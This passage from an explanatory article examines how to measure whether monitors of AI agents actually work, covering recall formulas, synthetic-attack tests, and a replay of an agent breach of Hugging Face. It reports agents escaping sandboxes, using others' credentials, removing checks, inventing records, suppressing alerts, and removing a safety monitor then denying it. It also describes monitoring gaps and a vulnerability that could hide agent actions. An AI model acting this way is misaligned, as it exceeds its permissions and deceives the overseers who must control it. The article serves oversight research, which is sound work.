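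A precision of about one-third is high for a monitor of rare events. The load on reviewers is also manageable, since 1,200 flags in ten months is about four a day, and reviewing them all at three minutes each would take 60 hours. But about 800 of those flags were false alarms, and each could have had serious consequences for a child if an adult had acted on it without checking.

The law in Tennessee and Florida makes such consequences more likely by requiring schools to tell the police whenever a pupil hints at violence in any form, so staff can't wait until they are reasonably sure. In Tennessee, an eighth-grader whose friends had teased her about her complexion replied with a crude remark about killing Mexicans on Thursday. According to her mother, police arrested, interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent a night in jail. A reviewer who had read the whole exchange and could use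 their own judgement would probably have called the girl's parents instead.

In Polk County, Florida, Gaggle flagged about 500 pupils over four years, and the authorities arrested or involuntarily hospitalised at least 72 of them, about one in seven. The figure doesn't show how many were in real danger, so it can't support the claim of "wrongful arrests" in the article's title. Some may have been suicidal and needed help. But a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center says many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic, so even a justified intervention can do harm.

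A member of the Lawrence school board defended the monitoring as a trade "for the greater good". Whether it is depends on how much violence the monitoring prevents, and Wilkins found little evidence that it prevents any. If reports to the police seldom prevent attacks, C_FN is much smaller than the full harm of a school shooting, and a school should be more certain of the threat before it makes a report.

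## How to tell whether a deployed monitor works

When a company reports a user to the police, somebody eventually finds out whether the threat was real, but nobody investigates the conversations that the monitor didn't flag. A company can therefore measure precision (the share of flags that are correct) by reading its flags, but it has no such direct way to measure recall (the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags). A month without alerts may mean that there was no harmful behaviour or that the monitor missed all of it. Random audits help with fairly common harm, but very rare harm requires enormous samples, and the reviewers have to recognise the harm when they read it.

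Companies use four substitutes, each of which answers a narrower question.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Constructed transcripts of attacks | What share of these attacks the monitor flags | Whether real attacks resemble them |
| Replay of a past incident | Whether today's monitor would have flagged that incident, and how soon | How it would do on a different kind of incident |
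| Comparison with cases that people reported | Whether the monitor misses things that people notice | How many cases both miss |
| Outside review | Whether some traffic escapes the monitor, and whether the company describes its system accurately | Usually not the share of real cases that the monitor catches |

### From the harmful act to a decision

A flag does no good unless somebody acts on it. The monitor has to run on the harmful interaction and flag it, any later filters have to keep the flag, and a reviewer has to escalate the case, which means passing it to someone who can stop the agent or close the account. End-to-end recall is the share of harmful interactions that get all the way through:

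end-to-end recall = coverage × monitor recall × survival through later filters × reviewer escalation

Suppose the monitor runs on 90% of harmful interactions and flags 80% of those. The filters keep 90% of the correct flags, and reviewers escalate 90% of the harmful cases they see. Then

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 58%

Of 100 harmful interactions, 42 lead to no action, although no stage loses more than a fifth of those that reach it. Even a monitor with perfect recall would raise the share that leads to action only from 58% to 73%.

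The multiplication is exact if the company measures each rate on the harmful cases that the previous stage passed on. It gives the wrong result when the rates come from different sets of cases. For instance, reviewers who escalate 90% of blatant test cases may escalate far fewer of the ambiguous ones that a good monitor sends them.

Coverage is easy to misread because it means the share of harmful interactions that a company monitors, while companies usually report the share of all traffic. If a company monitors 99% of its traffic but half of the harmful interactions are in the other 1%, coverage is 50% and end-to-end recall falls to 32%.

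In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was already monitoring many of its most advanced training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but the monitoring did not cover the cybersecurity tests in which the attack began.

The formula also doesn't account for time. An escalation counts as a success even if the agent stole the database two days earlier, so a company should report the delay between the harmful act and the escalation as well.

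### Tests with constructed attacks

A company that constructs an attack knows the transcript is harmful, so it can calculate recall directly. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) describes SHUSHCAST, a prototype test of how well monitors catch AI agents secretly working on a side task. METR suggests that such measurements could help a company decide how much and what kind of monitoring it needs to use a powerful agent safely.

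The most informative version sends the attacks through the whole pipeline without telling the reviewers. If 58 of 100 planted attacks led to an escalation, the 95% range for the true rate would be about 48% to 67%. That range accounts only for sampling error, not for differences between planted and real attacks. If a monitor flags 95% of attacks like those in the test and 30% of other attacks, and half of the real attacks are of other kinds, it will flag only about 63% of real attacks. Running more tests with the same kind of attack would not reveal this problem.

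Small changes to how a test is built can greatly affect the measured recall. In the Anthropic tests mentioned earlier, recall fell from 87% to 32% when the testers surrounded the same difficult transcripts with long stretches of harmless text.

Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions a study of models that often reason about what a test is measuring. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. This surprised the researchers, since one would expect a model to behave better when it knows it is being tested. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use. The study did not cover monitors, but if a company tests its monitor on transcripts from such evaluations, the misbehaviour in them may look different from misbehaviour in real use.

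OpenAI tries to make its test material more realistic by removing identifying details from real conversations and having models continue them. For agents, another language model simulates the results of tool calls, but inconsistencies in the simulation can still reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

OpenAI also uses auditor agents, which change a task or its environment, observe how the model responds and adapt the next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI can then check whether its safeguards detect these failures. This is a harder test than a fixed collection, but it covers only failures that the auditors provoke.

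A monitor's measured recall can go out of date when the company changes the model being monitored. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says that its advanced models, including Astra, have gained more control over what their written reasoning reveals. A monitor that depends on this reasoning could therefore catch a smaller share of a new model's misbehaviour than it did in tests on an old one.

### OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents

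In March 2026 OpenAI published results from the monitor that checks its staff's coding agents. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking to read the agents' reasoning and tool use. It raised about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, and none at the highest level. Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found its models were sometimes too eager to get around restrictions while pursuing a user's goal.

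The higher a monitor's recall, the more reassuring the absence of top-level alerts is. Suppose the sessions contained five cases that deserved such an alert, and the monitor caught or missed each one independently. The chance of missing all five would be about 0.03% (0.2⁵) with 80% recall, but 59% with 10% recall. The absence of alerts is therefore good evidence that the agents are safe only if other evidence shows that the monitor would have recognised a severe case.

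OpenAI said that it sent the more serious cases to a human reviewer within 30 minutes. AiNews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* calls the system real-time, but IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that the system reviewed sessions after they ended. If an agent did something harmful in the first minute of a four-hour session, a reviewer might not have learned of it for more than four hours.

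OpenAI also compared the monitor's flags with employees' reports. The monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported independently, as well as others that they hadn't. If employees noticed a random selection of the harmful cases, this comparison would be a good way to estimate recall. With 40 reports, all flagged, the rule of three would put recall above about 92%.

Checking a monitor against employee reports can overstate its recall, because employees mostly notice obvious cases and the monitor may too. Suppose there were 200 harmful cases, 40 obvious and 160 subtle. Employees report the 40 obvious ones, and the monitor flags all of those but only 32 of the subtle ones. It flags every case the employees reported, but only 72 of the 200 harmful cases, so its recall is 36%.

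A company can widen the comparison by using evidence from people who never file a report. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses reasoning models to examine users' responses for signs that the AI system did something wrong. This can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. It works much less well for misuse, because a fraudster who gets the bank message he wanted has no reason to complain.

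Sometimes the person who notices harmful behaviour has no connection with the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting* describes a moderator who restored a wiki's front page nine times because of activity by AI agents. Network addresses linked to OpenAI appeared in the site's logs on June 21, and the activity stopped the next day, but he spent another five weeks cleaning up. According to The Next Web, no automated system caught any of it. Four researchers later found the case by working out where such agents might go. A company that counts only its own employees' reports would miss cases like this one.

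### GovAI's objections

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, examined the published evidence on monitors that check AI agents' actions after they have happened. Its 2026 winter fellowship report, *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, concludes that outsiders can't judge the overall effectiveness of such monitoring at OpenAI or Anthropic from what the two companies have published. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about such monitoring.

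GovAI objects to OpenAI's comparison because agreement with employees means little if employees catch only obvious misbehaviour. It also objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags reach a person. Later filters can discard flags, and have done so in real cases, such as the two flags on Claude Mythos Preview's accidental deletions mentioned earlier.

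GovAI's recommendations correspond closely to the formula for end-to-end recall.

| What GovAI recommends | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Report the share of model outputs monitored, for each type of deployment | Coverage, if harm is spread like the traffic |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to human review | Monitor recall × survival through later filters |
| Report the share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Reviewer escalation |
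| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Whether anyone could still prevent the harm |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to possible real ones | Whether the measured rates apply to real attacks |

The criticism concerns the published evidence, so it doesn't show that either company's monitors work badly. Anthropic has since published detailed sampling rates, and OpenAI has described which workloads it monitors and given detection times for two incidents. These disclosures partly meet the recommendations on coverage and delay, but OpenAI's October description still didn't include detection rates.

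Companies have a reasonable argument for not publishing precise coverage figures, because attackers could use them to find where monitoring is thin, and a future model might learn this from its training data. A company could share those figures with outside reviewers in confidence. The argument is much weaker for the share of planted attacks that reviewers escalate, because it doesn't reveal where the gaps are.

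### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

After expanding its monitoring into the four-layer system described earlier, OpenAI ran the recorded activity from the July incident through it. Business Today reports that in this replay the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had said that the monitoring it had by then would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach.

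The replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation. The table of events in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* allows a rough check. After OpenAI rebuilt the affected software, the agents regained internet access at 00:06 UTC on July 8. They first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on July 11. An alert 30 minutes after they regained access would have come 76 hours before they obtained the data.

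"More than 30 hours" is compatible with 76 hours, but it would be an odd way to describe it. OpenAI may have counted a later event as the escape, or replayed only part of the activity. Agents had also reached the internet in May, more than six weeks before the breach. A monitor that caught them then would have given OpenAI far more time.

A replay has an advantage over a constructed attack because the behaviour really happened. It is also worth repeating whenever a company changes its monitor. But the developers know what they are looking for. OpenAI acknowledges that when it searched past training and test records after the incident, it used what it had learned to improve its monitors' recall for the same types of behaviour. It doesn't say whether the later replay benefited from those improvements. If the replay did, its result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar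 attack.

One success is also little evidence about recall, since a monitor that caught only half of all such incidents would have an even chance of passing this test. Live agents that knew about the monitor might also act differently from the agents in a recording, which can't respond to it.

The greatest uncertainty is how people would have responded to the alert. OpenAI had warnings before the breach, even without its misbehaviour monitors. In late May, an internal team noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool raised an alert on June 27. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

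On July 5, OpenAI opened a security incident after the agents' activity caused an outage. The leaders who handled it didn't know about the message board, and the tests resumed after repairs. The June alert had reached the reviewers but failed at the escalation step. A faster monitor wouldn't have prevented the breach if the staff on duty had made the same decision.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. In June, the test continued unless somebody decided it was dangerous enough to stop.

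The rule helps only if someone receives the alert. In its August report, OpenAI described paging staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. By late October, according to Diario TI, false alarms had kept it from doing this for every workload. Only alerts from training the most advanced models could page staff at night. Pages for internal use of Codex were turned off, and all others were limited to working hours.

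An alert raised at 6 p.m. on Friday and read at 9 a.m. on Monday has waited 63 hours, more than twice the 30-hour lead in the replay. Poor precision can therefore lower end-to-end recall, because a company that can't trust its alerts can't reasonably wake people for all of them, and real ones may be read too late.

### A live detection in September

The September case described earlier is better evidence than the replay. The monitor was running on live traffic, and the developers couldn't tune it to an incident that hadn't happened yet. It flagged the incident within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, so OpenAI could investigate while the training run was still under way.

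The 15 minutes don't show that the system had become twice as fast since the Hugging Face incident, because the behaviour was different and the 30 minutes come from a simulation. The quick human response may also be unrepresentative, because it happened during training, the only kind of work for which OpenAI could page people around the clock by October.

This case also became known because the monitor worked. If there were five similar incidents and the system's end-to-end recall were only 20%, OpenAI would expect to detect one and could report it truthfully, while the other four would go unrecorded. A live detection proves that the whole system can work, but not how often it does.

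### What outside reviewers found

An outside reviewer can check things that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to publish. METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot from July 21 to August 11, 2026, to find out how much agent activity it covered and whether agents could, in principle, disable or get around it. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's recent actions from the monitor. This finding doesn't show that any agent had hidden its actions this way.

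They also estimated that when internal agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, only about 75% to 94% of their traffic was eligible for monitoring. In March OpenAI had said that it monitored 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because coding is only part of what agents do and OpenAI had introduced new models in the meantime. But the difference shows how much a coverage figure depends on which traffic it includes.

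Some eligible traffic can also go unreviewed. This may have happened to about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July. If the same loss applied to all eligible traffic, which nobody has established, actual coverage would have been between 68% and 85%. Using the other three rates from the worked example, end-to-end recall would have been between 44% and 55%.

The reviewers had unusually good access. According to CNA, each organisation sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and talk to some of the technical staff. They used OpenAI-issued devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The reviewers had agreed not to disclose independently what it removed, so readers can't tell whether the missing parts would change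 their view.

METR has had more freedom to comment on redactions elsewhere. Its staff and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerned the Hugging Face incident. The published report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of internal agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, makes a similar statement about all four companies. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the reviewers considered the missing text important, even though the text itself stays hidden.

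The pilot's findings apply to OpenAI's monitoring as it stood on July 21, before most of the expansion, so they can't establish whether the newer system is much better. OpenAI says it has fixed the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this. Diario TI reports that METR corrected its announcement on October 29, because it had originally said that all the fixes were complete when one was still in progress.

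Agents have also weakened monitoring during ordinary coding tasks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports two cases from October 2026, neither of which OpenAI put in its most severe category. One agent suppressed security alerts, and another removed a safety monitor and then wrongly denied it. Both had considered whether to preserve the safeguards but took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said it didn't yet have a satisfying explanation and was testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for reasons to justify doing so.

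A test that feeds constructed transcripts straight to a monitor can't reveal this kind of failure, because the monitor is always on during the test. The company also has to compare the number of sessions its agents run with the number its monitor scores. The count of sessions run should come from records that the agents can't change.
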